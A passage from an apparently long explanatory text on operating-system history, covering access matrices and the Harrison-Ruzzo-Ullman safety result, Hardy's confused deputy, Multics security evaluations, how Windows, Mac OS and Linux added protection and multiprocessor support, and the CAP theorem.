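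Sharing memory was also a problem. The translation device on the Model 40 had one entry for each real page, and each entry could identify only one user, so a selected group of users could not share a page. Comeau admitted in 1982 that sharing data had "always been unpleasant in VM" and that nobody had found an elegant solution.

By then IBM had added several ways for virtual machines to exchange data. One simulated the hardware that connected the channels of two real computers. The Virtual Machine Communication Facility (1976) and the Inter-User Communication Vehicle (1980) let programs in different virtual machines send each other messages through CP. Comeau complained that these all did essentially the same job and that programmers should have extended the first one. None of them let two copies of CMS safely write to the same minidisk.

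The Shared File System, which IBM added in the late 1980s, made this unnecessary. A server in its own virtual machine managed the disks, and users' copies of CMS sent it requests to read and write files. Because a single program allocated the blocks, Ann's chapter and Ben's table could no longer end up in the same place. The server also let only one person change a file at a time. CMS now had a file system for many users, about twenty years after Creasy's group had built one for a single user. Existing programs could use much of it through the old CMS file interface. But customers worried about its speed, and Varian complains that its new command names clashed with ones that installations already used.

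Some of that delay had little to do with virtual machines. Creasy's group knew about file systems with shared areas but chose a simpler design because it lacked the people and time. Richard Bayles, the main designer of CP-67, later said that the first thing he would do differently was add file sharing early on. He remembered that the group discussed it in late 1967 and decided against it because it would have made them look like competitors of the TSS team, "which we in fact were".

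## Access control between users of one machine

CP and the hardware beneath it could keep Ann's files apart from Ben's, but people who work together usually want something between full separation and full access. Ann may want Ben to read her results without changing them. She may also want to stop him from letting Carol read them. The system therefore has to record who may read, change or pass on each file, and check that record whenever a program tries to access one.

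Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a general form for the record, the *access matrix*. Each column stands for an *object*, meaning anything that needs protection. Each row stands for a *domain*, meaning anything that can hold rights of its own, such as a user or a program. A program can be both, since users need the right to run it and it needs rights to files. Here is a matrix for two users, one program and two files:

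| | Results (file) | Statistics (file) | Compiler (program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | owner, read, write | | call |
| Ben | read | | call |
| Compiler | | write | |

Ben can read Results, but he can't write to it because his cell doesn't contain "write". Neither user can access Statistics, where the compiler records which features of the programming language people use.

The matrix also needs rules for changing it. In Lampson's scheme, Ann can add any right to Results to anyone's row, because she owns the file. Ben can't pass on his right to read it, because that right lacks the mark that would let him, called the copy flag. A domain with "control" over another can remove rights from the other's row. Lampson left open whether an owner should be able to take back a right she had given, though most systems of the time allowed it.

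Access control works only if the system can identify who is making each request. Lampson imagined programs that communicate only by messages, with the system putting the sender's number at the front of each one. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot change the first number.

### Lists, capabilities and rings

On a real machine, most users have no rights to most files, so the matrix is almost empty and designers store only the filled cells. A column stored with its object is called an *access list*. The list for Results contains Ann's name with her rights and Ben's name with his. Lampson saw the access list as a generalisation of CTSS, which checked the name a user had logged in with.

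If designers store each row with its domain instead, they get a list of *capabilities*. A capability is a token that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. Programs can hold capabilities and pass them on, but the hardware or supervisor prevents programs from making their own.

Access lists make it easy to find out who can read Results, and capabilities make it easy to find out everything the compiler can reach. Many systems used both. They checked the access list once, when a program opened a file, then gave the program a capability for later reads and writes.

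When a program first asked for a segment of memory, the Multics supervisor looked up the user on the segment's access list and copied the permissions into a descriptor. The hardware then checked the descriptor each time the program used the segment. Multics kept the access list in the directory that contained the segment. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), which reprints their 1974 study of Multics security, describes a user named Jones who has no access to a segment but can add himself to its access list because he can modify the directory.

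Access lists distinguished between users, but Multics also had to distinguish between programs working for the same user. For example, the supervisor needed access to a table that recorded Ann's identity, but if her own programs could change that table, she could impersonate any user. Multics therefore had eight *rings*, numbered from 0 to 7, with fewer privileges in the higher-numbered rings. The core of the supervisor ran in ring 0. The first Multics hardware had no rings, so the supervisor kept eight sets of descriptors for each user's process and switched between them when a program in one ring called a program in another. The next machine, the Honeywell 6180, had rings in its hardware.

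### Where a right can end up

Jones reached the segment in one step, but longer routes are harder to see. Suppose one command lets anybody who can read a file add it to a project folder, and another lets project leaders open the folder to visitors. Each command might be reasonable, but together they let a visitor read Ann's results. Before Ann gives Ben a right, she would like to know whether any series of commands could spread it to someone she doesn't trust.

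Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. Their model has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command can check that certain rights are present in the matrix, and if they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. The command for letting a friend read a file looks like this:

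```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

The *safety question* is whether, from a given starting matrix, any sequence of commands can add a particular right to a cell that didn't contain it. If no sequence can, the matrix is safe for that right. Ann should remove herself and anyone else she trusts from the matrix before asking. Otherwise the answer would be "unsafe" simply because she could hand out the right herself.

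Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system. Their proof makes an access matrix simulate a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that works on a tape divided into cells, each containing one symbol. The machine has a finite number of states and reads one cell at a time. Depending on its state and the symbol there, it writes a new symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. By a standard result, no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a given final state.

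In the imitation, each cell of the tape becomes a row and column of the matrix. Suppose the first four cells contain W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state q, looking at the second cell:

| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | W | own | | |
| s₂ | | X, q | own | |
| s₃ | | | Y | own |
| s₄ | | | | Z, end |

The symbols and states are now "rights" that each cell has to itself. The right "own" records which cell comes next, and "end" marks the last cell used so far. Suppose the machine has the rule "in state q, on finding X, write Y, move left and enter state p". The matching command takes two neighbouring cells and checks that the first owns the second and that the second has q and X. It then replaces q and X in the second cell with Y and adds p to the first. The entry for s₁ is now W, p and the entry for s₂ is Y, which matches the result of the machine's move. If the machine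 moves beyond the last cell, another command creates a new row and column and moves the "end" mark there.

At most one command applies at each step, so the matrix can change only as the machine does. The right that stands for the final state can appear in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided the safety question for every matrix would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues also showed that, for one fixed set of commands, no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

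An algorithm can always decide safety if commands are restricted to one operation each. But this rules out most real systems, where even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and one to record its owner. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, though deciding it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Banning deletion leaves safety undecidable, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. The most encouraging result came from Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also in 1976. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, describes their work as a specific system in which safety can be decided in time proportional to the system's size.

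The proof for commands with one operation had a mistake that several textbooks repeated, according to Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. The proof assumed that deletions could never matter to a leak, but under the original paper's definition, deleting a right and then entering it again in the same cell counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof, and the main result still holds, including under the definition they think the original paper intended.

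Harrison and colleagues didn't want the result to discourage people trying to verify operating systems. They compared it with a result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular language isn't. Similarly, a designer can choose simple rules and prove that they are safe. Continually adding rules to a system that already works is riskier, because a new command may let users combine the old ones to gain access they shouldn't have, and no general method can tell whether it does.

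### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a case where the harm took only one step and every check worked as its designers intended. It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time-sharing services, about eleven years before he wrote. (He calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.)

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. Later, the staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in SYSX. That directory also contained BILL, the company's billing records. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The operating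 system let the compiler open BILL because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

In the access matrix, the user's row had nothing under BILL, but the compiler's row had "write" under every file in SYSX because of its licence. The operating system identified the compiler correctly and looked up the correct cell, but it could not detect that the compiler was using its own right to carry out the user's request. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". Its two principals were the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it used authority from both without distinguishing between them.

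Hardy couldn't find a check to add to the compiler that would solve the problem. The compiler couldn't refuse to write outside the user's directory, because people had good reasons to put their output elsewhere. It couldn't refuse to write to SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX had other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever the staff added another.

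Changing the access lists wouldn't have worked either. BILL's list could exclude the compiler, but the compiler had to be able to write to STAT, so a user could still name STAT and destroy the statistics.

Like the editor that printed the CTSS passwords, the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became insecure when someone elsewhere gave the compiler a new permission. Hardy saw the same thing happen with the rules for opening files. Each new permission made some previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time he wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

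Tymshare patched the problem by adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could specify whether it was using the company's authority or the user's. If it tried to open BILL with the user's authority, the operating system would refuse. This fixed the compiler, but some other programs needed more than two hats, and some rights had nothing to do with files.

With capabilities, the compiler no longer has to choose whose authority to use. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT, and a user who wants debugging information gives it a capability for the output file. The compiler writes the statistics using the first and the debugging information using the second. A user who knows the name BILL but has no capability for that file cannot give the compiler permission to write there.

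Hardy thought that capabilities had to be the foundation of an operating system, and that systems which added them to older mechanisms sometimes lost more than they gained. If he was right, the operating system would need to be redesigned. But he was also senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS, so he had an interest in this conclusion and in his report that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists. Programmers can also get much of the benefit on an ordinary Unix system. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a small launcher program with limited rights can open the output file and pass the open file to the compiler, which then never has to open a file by a name that the user chose. This requires changing how the compiler receives its files, but not the operating system.

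### The evidence on patching

The US Air Force had a more direct reason to ask whether it could repair existing systems. It wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but no system it could buy would reliably keep secret files from someone trying to get at them. It therefore used separate computers and cleared every user of each computer for the most highly classified information on it. A panel of experts thought this might cost an extra $100 million a year.

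Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the panel's conclusion that designers had assumed any violation of the rules would be an accident. Their protections therefore guarded against mistakes, and a determined programmer could get round them. The panel thought there was little chance of securing such a system after it was built and "no way to make local patches". It also had little faith in "tiger teams", experts who tried to break into a system so that its owners could fix the holes they found. Every known team had broken in, and a failure would have shown only that the team hadn't found a way in.

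Anderson proposed building systems around a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program. It must meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson tested these requirements against Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when a program needed input or output, the supervisor took over and ran with the memory check turned off. The supervisor therefore had to count as part of the monitor. With its supporting software, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to check completely.

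The third requirement also helps explain why adding checks could make things worse, since each one gives people more to analyse. In *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, Weissman had already described isolating the security controls on an ordinary IBM 360 so that people could examine them carefully.

The panel opposed patches but did not insist on redesigning everything. A *security kernel*, the software part of the reference monitor, could go at the centre of a new operating system. It could also go in a control program like CP-67 or VM/370, an added layer on which each user could run an existing operating system. The panel also thought that existing machines could safely run a system that only answered database queries, as long as users couldn't write programs and the staff who built and maintained it were trustworthy. Its case against patches was strongest for systems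 that let untrusted people run any program they liked.

Karger and Schell tested Multics, which the Air Force hoped would suit a Pentagon computer with both Secret and Top Secret users. They looked for one weakness in each of three areas: the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They worked part-time and under roughly the conditions a spy would face. To test the hardware, they wrote a program that attempted a forbidden operation once a minute. In 1,100 hours it found no component failures, but it did find a design error that let a program read or write a segment without permission by using a certain arrangement of instructions. Honeywell said the error came from a modification to the processor at MIT, and that engineers then made the same change to every other Multics processor.

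Some of the software weaknesses resembled the one in Hardy's compiler. A user's program could ask a ring 0 program to store a result at a given address. If the ring 0 program didn't check the address properly, the user could make it write where only ring 0 was allowed to write. The 6180 checked such addresses in hardware. Programmers also found and removed many of the software bugs, according to Multicians, a history site run by people who worked on Multics.

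Karger and Schell also hid a *trap door*, a concealed way around the protections, in the 6180 development system at MIT. Honeywell then unknowingly sent it to the Pentagon with the rest of Multics. It was harmless, but changing a single instruction would have made it a real one. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it until a security audit at General Motors about a year after publication.

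"Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis" concluded in 1974 that Multics was much more secure than its competitors and suitable for a Pentagon computer whose users all had at least Secret clearance, but not safe for a computer that anyone might use. The paper argued that patches and add-ons wouldn't be enough to make it safe for that use, and that it would need restructuring around a security kernel.

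Later events fit this only partly. Honeywell gave Multics *mandatory access controls*, which are rules that even a file's owner can't override. For example, the owner of a Top Secret file can't make it readable to somebody cleared only for Secret. Honeywell shipped these controls to every customer, so application programmers had to make their programs work with them. With the controls, Multics received a B2 rating in 1985 under the US government's standard for secure systems. The Air Force had cancelled the project to rebuild Multics around a kernel in 1976, so Multics earned the rating without the redesign that Karger and Schell considered essential. They credit the original design, which had included security from the start. Other companies added similar controls to systems without that advantage and generally aimed for the much weaker B1 rating.

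In 2002 Karger and Schell thought security had become worse. They singled out Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), in which the US National Security Agency added mandatory controls to the existing Linux kernel. By their figures, the SELinux module and its example policy took up 1,767 kilobytes, not counting the rest of the Linux kernel, while all of ring 0 in the Multics of 1973 took up 628. SELinux clearly failed the requirement to be small. Even ring 0 may have been too large, since Multics had about 54,000 lines of code according to lecture slides from UC Riverside, still too many to verify formally.

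SELinux nevertheless became part of the standard Linux kernel and runs on Android phones, where it limits what a program can do if an attacker takes it over. Linux users got this protection without replacing their programs. Karger and Schell would presumably reply that an attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel can turn off SELinux along with the kernel's other protections. Whether SELinux counts as a success therefore depends on the attacker. Additions to existing kernels have made many attacks harder, but they haven't produced the kind of proof the Air Force wanted.

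The evidence against patching also comes from a small group of people. Schell managed the Air Force programme that commissioned Anderson's report, and he wrote the Multics study with Karger. Their 2002 review offers two secure systems as proof that kernels work. Schell helped to design one of them, GEMSOS, and Karger worked on the other, a security kernel for VAX computers. The VAX kernel is their best example of a secure kernel running a full commercial operating system. It was an added layer, a virtual machine monitor that kept good compatibility with existing software, so it was closer to CP than to Multics.

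### The administrator's final say

Harrison and colleagues used Unix as one of their examples but excluded its *superuser* in a footnote. On a traditional Unix system, this account can read and change every file, whatever permissions the owner has set. A machine needs such an account because someone has to create accounts, restore lost files and repair the system when its protections go wrong. In the access matrix, the superuser is a row with every right in every column. Ann therefore has to assume that she can trust the administrator before she can ask whether her file is safe from Ben.

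Mandatory controls move this authority but don't remove it. SELinux can restrict even the superuser's programs, but somebody has to write and install the policy. At the Pentagon, the rules came from the military classification system, and neither Ann nor Ben would have had any say in them. Van Vleck points out in *B2 Security Evaluation* that even on Multics, each organisation that installed the system chose how to use its security features.

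This arrangement works well for most of what users want. Ann and Ben can each decide who reads their own files, and if both need more disk space, the administrator can set limits. But suppose the machine needs a new version of the operating system. Ann wants it on Friday because it fixes a bug that is holding up her work, and Ben wants to wait until his calculation finishes the following Wednesday. The machine can't do both. The administrator picks a day, perhaps after asking them, and the system accepts the command because it came from the superuser. The access matrix records only who is allowed to shut down the machine, not how much the date matters to Ann or Ben.

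## Adding users and processors to systems already in use

The changes MIT's staff made to CTSS affected about 800 researchers and students, most of them at one university. By the early 1990s, Microsoft and Apple had millions of customers, who owned programs that other companies had written for a computer with one user and no protection. Linux, the free Unix-like system that Linus Torvalds started in 1991, separated users from the beginning, but its kernel was written for a single processor. The developers of all three had to drop these assumptions while people kept using the systems, and they couldn't expect everyone to replace their programs at once.

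### A second Windows beside the first

MS-DOS, which Microsoft sold from 1981, ran one program at a time and let it write anywhere in memory or on the disk. Windows began as a program on top of MS-DOS. By the early 1990s it could keep several programs open, but they shared one address space and each kept the processor until it released it. Windows 95 gave newer programs their own address spaces. It ran the older ones unmodified, but Microsoft's *Application Support* explains that they had to share a memory space.

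Windows 95 could store separate settings for each person who logged in. But neither it nor Windows 98 checked who was opening a file on the computer's own disk, so any user could read or delete another user's files. nullroute.lt's *Windows 98 User Profiles and Network Logon* therefore describes Windows 98 as not a true multi-user system. According to eWeek, Microsoft at the time would have said that security was a matter for businesses and networks, and so for a different product, Windows NT.

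Microsoft had begun NT in November 1988 with six engineers from Digital Equipment Corporation and one of its own. Lucovsky recalls in *Windows A Software Engineering Odyssey* that they wrote entirely new code, designed it from the start for security and for several processors, and treated anything that could crash the system as a bug. They gave files access lists, as Multics had. They planned to finish in 18 months but took three years longer. When NT shipped in July 1993, the team had 200 developers and 140 testers. *Climbing the Peak* (Zachary, 1993) puts the cost at more than $150 million.

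Much of the difficulty came from old programs. NT ran MS-DOS and older Windows programs on layers that imitated the systems they were written for. Some of the team had hoped to write one general translator for Windows programs, but this proved impossible, so nine programmers wrote workarounds for individual programs, choosing 200 to work on. About two months before the release, 80 percent of these ran well or very well, but a popular desktop publishing program still wouldn't print in some cases. All this code made NT bigger. Bill Gates had wanted it to run in eight megabytes of memory, but Zachary reports that he conceded most computers would need 12 to 16.

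Microsoft therefore sold two kinds of Windows for eight years, and most homes had the kind without protection. It moved home users to NT with Windows XP in October 2001, almost thirteen years after the project began. By then the system had grown to 40 million lines of code, with 1,800 developers and 2,200 testers, according to *How Many Lines of Code in Windows?* (2005).

### Why everyone was an administrator

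Windows XP could keep Ann's files from Ben, but on most home computers it didn't, because its setup program made every user an administrator by default. Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* acknowledges this default. In the access matrix, each family member's row was close to the superuser's.

Changing the default would have broken a lot of software. Many programs saved a user's settings in the program's own folder or in a part of the registry (the Windows settings database) that all users shared. Ordinary users, whom Microsoft called *standard users*, didn't have permission to write to either place. Developers had little reason to notice the mistake because they could assume their customers were administrators, and customers had to remain administrators for the programs to work.

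Windows itself had similar problems. Russinovich's *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* describes companies that had made their staff standard users but couldn't do the same for employees who travelled. Windows XP did not distinguish between changing the time zone and changing the clock. Only administrators could change the clock, because some security protocols rely on it, so travelling employees needed administrator rights to change their time zone.

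Windows Vista, which reached home users in 2007, separated those two rights and introduced User Account Control, which included a way to run old programs without giving them the rights they expected. Suppose Ann is a standard user, and an old program tries to save her settings in `C:\Windows\Application.ini`.

1. Ann has no right to write in the Windows folder, so the ordinary access check would refuse.
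2. Windows checks whether the program is an old one. It counts as old if it is a 32-bit program, is running without administrator rights, and has no *manifest*, a file that marks it as written for Vista.
3. If so, a driver in the file system changes the destination to `C:\Users\Ann\AppData\Local\VirtualStore\Windows\Application.ini`. Ann can write there, so the program carries on as if it had changed the original.
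4. When the program next reads its settings, Windows looks in Ann's private folder first. It uses the shared file only if she has no copy of her own.

If Ben runs the same program, his settings go into his own folder. Windows treated shared registry settings in much the same way.

This layer let a program written for one user serve two without anyone rewriting it, but it had a weakness similar to that of IBM's virtual machines. If the program kept a customer list in the Windows folder, Ann and Ben would each add names to a private copy and neither would see the other's. Microsoft excluded program files from redirection because a program that updated itself would otherwise have given Ann a private new version that an administrator's updates couldn't reach. Under Vista, these self-updates failed instead. MCPmag's *Under Secure Control* (2007) warned readers not to rely on redirection as a permanent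 solution.

Microsoft also had to stop developers from writing more programs like this. In Vista, even an administrator normally worked with a standard user's rights and had to approve a prompt before a program could use full administrator rights, so developers could no longer assume their programs would have them. Many customers found the prompts irritating, and Microsoft reduced their number in Windows 7.

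### Apple's failed repair

The original Macintosh of 1984 also ran one program at a time. Apple later let people keep several open, but as in early Windows, the programs shared memory and took turns voluntarily. Over the years, programs came to depend on shared memory. They read and changed system variables at fixed addresses, and popular add-ons replaced parts of the operating system with their own code. Memory protection would have stopped both practices.

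In 1994 Apple began a project called Copland to modernise the system. Copland was to have a new kernel with protected memory for background services, but ordinary Macintosh programs would still share one address space and take turns running, because too many would otherwise fail. Apple put off protecting those programs from one another until a later system, Gershwin. Even with this compromise, Apple could not finish Copland. Developers received a very unstable early version, the release date kept slipping while Apple added features, and the company cancelled the project in August 1996.

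Apple then looked for an operating system to buy. In December 1996 it announced that it would buy NeXT, the company Steve Jobs had founded after leaving Apple, for around $400 million. NeXT's system was based on Unix and already had protected memory and separate users. Apple first planned to have developers rewrite their programs for NeXT's interfaces, but large software companies showed little interest. In 1998 Apple offered developers Carbon, a version of the old Macintosh interface without the functions that couldn't work under memory protection, so they could adapt their programs instead of starting again.

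Mac OS X went on sale in March 2001. Programs that nobody had adapted ran in Classic, a complete copy of Mac OS 9 running as one program on the new system. Old programs could still crash each other inside Classic, but they couldn't crash anything outside it. Some customers waited years for adapted versions of their programs. QuarkXPress, a page-layout program that many designers relied on, had no Mac OS X version until 2003. Apple left Classic out of its Intel computers in 2006 and dropped it altogether in 2007.

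### One lock around the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel kept tables that every program depended on, such as the list of free blocks of memory. On one processor, it protected them by not switching from kernel work for one program to kernel work for another unless the first had to wait. Kernel code could therefore take a block from the list without the risk that other kernel code would take the same block halfway through.

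This rule is not enough on two processors, because both can find the same block free and each give it to a different program, much as two copies of CMS could on a shared minidisk.

*An Implementation Of Multiprocessor Linux* (Cox, 1995) describes a way to keep the old rule true. Before entering the kernel, a processor had to take a lock, stored as one bit in memory. If another processor held the lock, the processor waited in a tight loop until the bit was clear. Only one processor could be in the kernel at a time, so almost all the existing kernel code could stay as it was. Developers called this the big kernel lock, and it reached ordinary users in 1996 with Linux 2.0.

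Two programs could now calculate at the same time, but the kernel could serve only one of them at a time. Cox warned that programs that mainly read and wrote data might run little faster than on a single processor. He saw the lock as a first step that developers could gradually refine by using locks that each covered a smaller part of the kernel.

In the next big step, developers moved the lock from the entrance of the kernel to the routines inside that seemed to need it. *BKL* (Lindsley and Hansen, 2002) reports that the number of calls that took the lock rose from 9 to 761 in a single version. Two processors could now be in the kernel together, as long as they weren't both in those routines. From then on, a developer could work on one routine without changing the rest.

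A typical case was a device that only one program should open at a time. Its driver, the part of the kernel that controls the device, kept a flag:

```
if (opened) return BUSY;
... prepare the device ...
opened = 1;
```

Without a lock, two processors can both read the flag as 0 before either sets it to 1, and both will open the device. The big lock prevented this because general file code took it before calling the driver. To remove the driver's dependence on the lock, a developer made the following changes:

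1. Replace the test at the top with `test_and_set`, an operation that sets the flag to 1 and returns its old value. The hardware guarantees that no other processor can get in between.
2. Delete the line that sets the flag at the end. The first processor now gets 0 and continues, and the second gets 1 and returns BUSY.
3. In the routine that closes the device, clear the flag with a similar single operation, and delete the calls that take and release the big lock.

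The driver worked before and after the change, whether or not developers had converted other drivers. Once no driver needed the lock around its opening routine, developers could remove the lock from the general file code too.

Finding out what the lock was protecting took much longer than changing the code. A routine that already held the lock could take it again, so programmers often added it to be safe, usually without a comment. The lock also made unrelated work wait. Until shortly before Lindsley and Hansen wrote, a change to a list of webcams could hold up the network file server.

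They also describe a conversion that went wrong. When a program ended, the kernel held the lock for an average of 8 milliseconds while it cleaned up. Developers found that only two of the routines involved seemed to need the lock, and cut the time to 5.5 microseconds at worst. Soon people who had turned on a new feature that let the kernel switch tasks in the middle of its own work reported crashes as their computers started. The lock had also been preventing such switches during the clean-up. Without it, the kernel could mark a finished program as dead, switch to another task, and on its return mark the program as ready to run.

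In August 2000 the kernel developer Ingo Molnar wrote that 99 percent of the calls to the big kernel lock had been removed from the core of the kernel. Removing the rest, mostly in drivers and file systems, took another decade. Molnar (2008), in *"kill the Big Kernel Lock (BKL)" tree*, counted more than 1,300 places that still relied on the lock and estimated that removing most of them would take over ten more years at the current pace. Around the same time, a change to the lock's implementation made one benchmark about 40 percent slower. Corbet (2008), in *The big kernel lock strikes again*, reports that Torvalds chose a crude fix over a better lock, reasoning that a bad lock might push people to get rid of it.

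Removing the big kernel lock took three years. In 2010 Arnd Bergmann labelled the remaining drivers that needed the lock, so that people who didn't use them could build a kernel without it. Corbet (2010), in *The BKL end game*, counted 148 such modules. Bergmann gave other parts of the kernel their own smaller locks, sometimes without establishing whether they needed one. He made HPFS, an old file system with almost no users left, work only on computers with one processor, which he called a "rather awful" way out in *Total BKL removal, finally* (Bergmann, 2011). The big lock was gone in Linux 2.6.39, released in May 2011.

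### Old interfaces and working parts

| | Assumption dropped | Period | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | One user, no protection | 1988–2001 | 13 years | Over $150 million by 1993 |
| Mac OS | One user, no protection | 1994–2001 | 7 years | Around $400 million for NeXT, plus Copland and later development |
| Linux | One processor | 1996–2011 | 15 years | No total; developers' time and slower programs |

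Linux took longest, but its users had a working system throughout and could use a second processor from the first year. Developers replaced much of the kernel's internal structure through small patches that together amounted to a redesign.

They could do this because ordinary programs never dealt with the lock. A program called the kernel to open a file and got a result, and neither step depended on the number of processors. The old Macintosh interface, by contrast, let programs change the system's own memory. Apple could protect that memory and still support old programs only by confining them to a separate environment where the old interface still worked. Microsoft did much the same for MS-DOS programs in NT.

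The other difference was whether partly finished work was useful. A Linux kernel with half its drivers converted ran well, and User Account Control let old and new programs run side by side. Apple salvaged parts of Copland that could work without memory protection, including its new look and a file browser that could do several things at once, and released them in Mac OS 8 in 1997. But a Macintosh that protected some of its memory from some programs would still have crashed when another program wrote in the wrong place.

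Apple might still have failed if it had worked as the Linux developers did. Supporting a second processor required changes to the kernel, whereas adding protection meant restricting programs that thousands of companies had written. Linux had inherited its separation between users from the design of Unix, so its developers never had to take away a freedom that existing programs relied on.

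## Agreement among several machines and the CAP theorem

When Linux began to support a second processor, both processors shared memory, so one hardware operation could determine which had reached a device first. Two computers joined by a network share no memory. Each can learn about the other only through messages, which take time to arrive and sometimes never do.

A single machine puts events in order without special effort from its designers. Suppose Ann and Ben's laboratory has one microscope, and a program on one computer records who has it on Friday. If they both request it at the same moment, the program handles one request before the other, and anyone who checks the record afterwards sees the same name. The machine also fails all at once. If it loses power, nobody can book the microscope, but no other part of the system keeps using an out-of-date record.

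*The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2015) describes a single machine as easy and consistent but prone to failure. So the laboratory sets up two computers, one in London and one in Paris, each with a copy of the record. In a distributed system, each machine is called a *node* and each copy is called a *replica*.

Now Ann's request can reach London first while Ben's reaches Paris first. If each computer keeps the first name it receives, London has Ann and Paris has Ben. If each lets a later request replace an earlier one, London ends up with Ben and Paris with Ann. Part of the system can also fail while the rest keeps running. When London stops receiving messages from Paris, the Paris computer may have crashed, or it may still be taking bookings behind a broken cable. The London computer cannot distinguish the two cases, because it receives no messages in either.

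To discuss what can be done about this, computer scientists use three terms:

- *Consensus* means getting all the working nodes to settle on one value that some node proposed. Either name will do for the microscope, as long as every node records the same one. This is closer to arbitration than to aggregation, since nothing in it depends on who needs the microscope more.
- A *network partition* is a communication failure that splits the nodes into groups that can't exchange messages.
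- *Linearizability* means that several replicas behave like a single copy. Once Ann's booking has finished, anyone who then checks the record must see it or a later change, whichever node they ask. Someone who checks while the booking is still going through may see either the old record or the new one.

### The proof of the CAP theorem

In a talk in 2000, Eric Brewer, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the search company Inktomi, conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. People came to call this CAP and to summarise it as "pick any two". Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, gave the three words exact meanings and proved it:

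- *Consistency* is linearizability. All operations must fit into one order in which each looks "as if it were completed at a single instant". A read that begins after a write has finished must return the value from that write or from a later one.
- *Availability* means that any node that hasn't failed must respond to every request it receives. The response can take any finite time.
- *Partition tolerance* means that the service keeps both guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

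Suppose some program meets all three, and that the record on both nodes starts as "free".

1. The link between London and Paris breaks, and every message between them disappears.
2. Ann books the microscope in London. London hasn't failed, so by availability it must respond, and it must do so without hearing from Paris. The booking finishes.
3. Ben then asks Paris who has the microscope. Paris must respond too.
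4. Paris has received exactly the messages it would have received if Ann had never made a booking. In that case the right answer would be "free", so Paris answers "free".
5. Ben's read began after Ann's write had finished, so consistency required the answer "Ann".

The program has broken one of its guarantees, so no such program can exist. The proof works for any number of nodes, because Gilbert and Lynch divide them into two groups and cut every link between the groups. The proof doesn't depend on how the program works, so better programming can't avoid this result.

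Clocks help a little, because without them a node can't distinguish a lost message from a late one. Gilbert and Lynch show that an always-available service without clocks can't guarantee consistency even in runs where the network eventually delivers everything, because a node may have to answer before a message arrives. With clocks and a known limit on delivery time, a node can detect a loss. If a message takes at most 50 milliseconds and processing takes at most 10, a node that has asked another for the record and heard nothing after 50 + 50 + 10 = 110 milliseconds can conclude that a message was lost. The service can then be consistent whenever the network delivers every message, and risk out-of-date answers only when a message is lost.

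### Corrections to "pick any two"

In 2012 Brewer called the slogan misleading. Partitions are rare, and without one a system has little reason to give up either consistency or availability. The choice arises when a node has waited too long for a reply. The node must then either cancel the operation, which reduces availability, or go ahead and risk inconsistency. Retrying only postpones the choice. One system can choose differently for different operations, data and users. In Brewer's view, the theorem rules out only a tiny part of what designers might want to build.

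Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, went further and argued that people should stop using the theorem to reason about real systems. Much of his complaint is about the word "available". Engineers use it for something they measure, such as the proportion of requests that get a good answer within half a second, while Gilbert and Lynch use it for a property of an algorithm. Their definition is looser than the everyday one because a service that responds after a week counts as available. It is also stricter, because a service that nearly always responds at once doesn't count if a user who is cut off from its main node can't make changes.

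Kleppmann also found a gap in the proof. Since the definition of availability has no deadline, a node can satisfy it by waiting for the partition to end and then answering correctly. The contradiction appears only if a partition can last forever. But then the replicas may never be able to exchange updates, so even *eventual consistency*, the much weaker guarantee that all replicas end up with the same value, is impossible. As stated, the theorem therefore doesn't separate linearizability from eventual consistency, though people usually cite it for that distinction. Kleppmann repaired it by considering runs in which every message eventually arrives. In those runs, a service that always responds can guarantee eventual consistency but not linearizability. He thought the repaired result was correct but "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result".

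In its place he suggested asking how long each operation has to wait for the network. He collected the best that any algorithm can do, from results that mostly predate CAP:

| Guarantee | What users can rely on | Writes | Reads |
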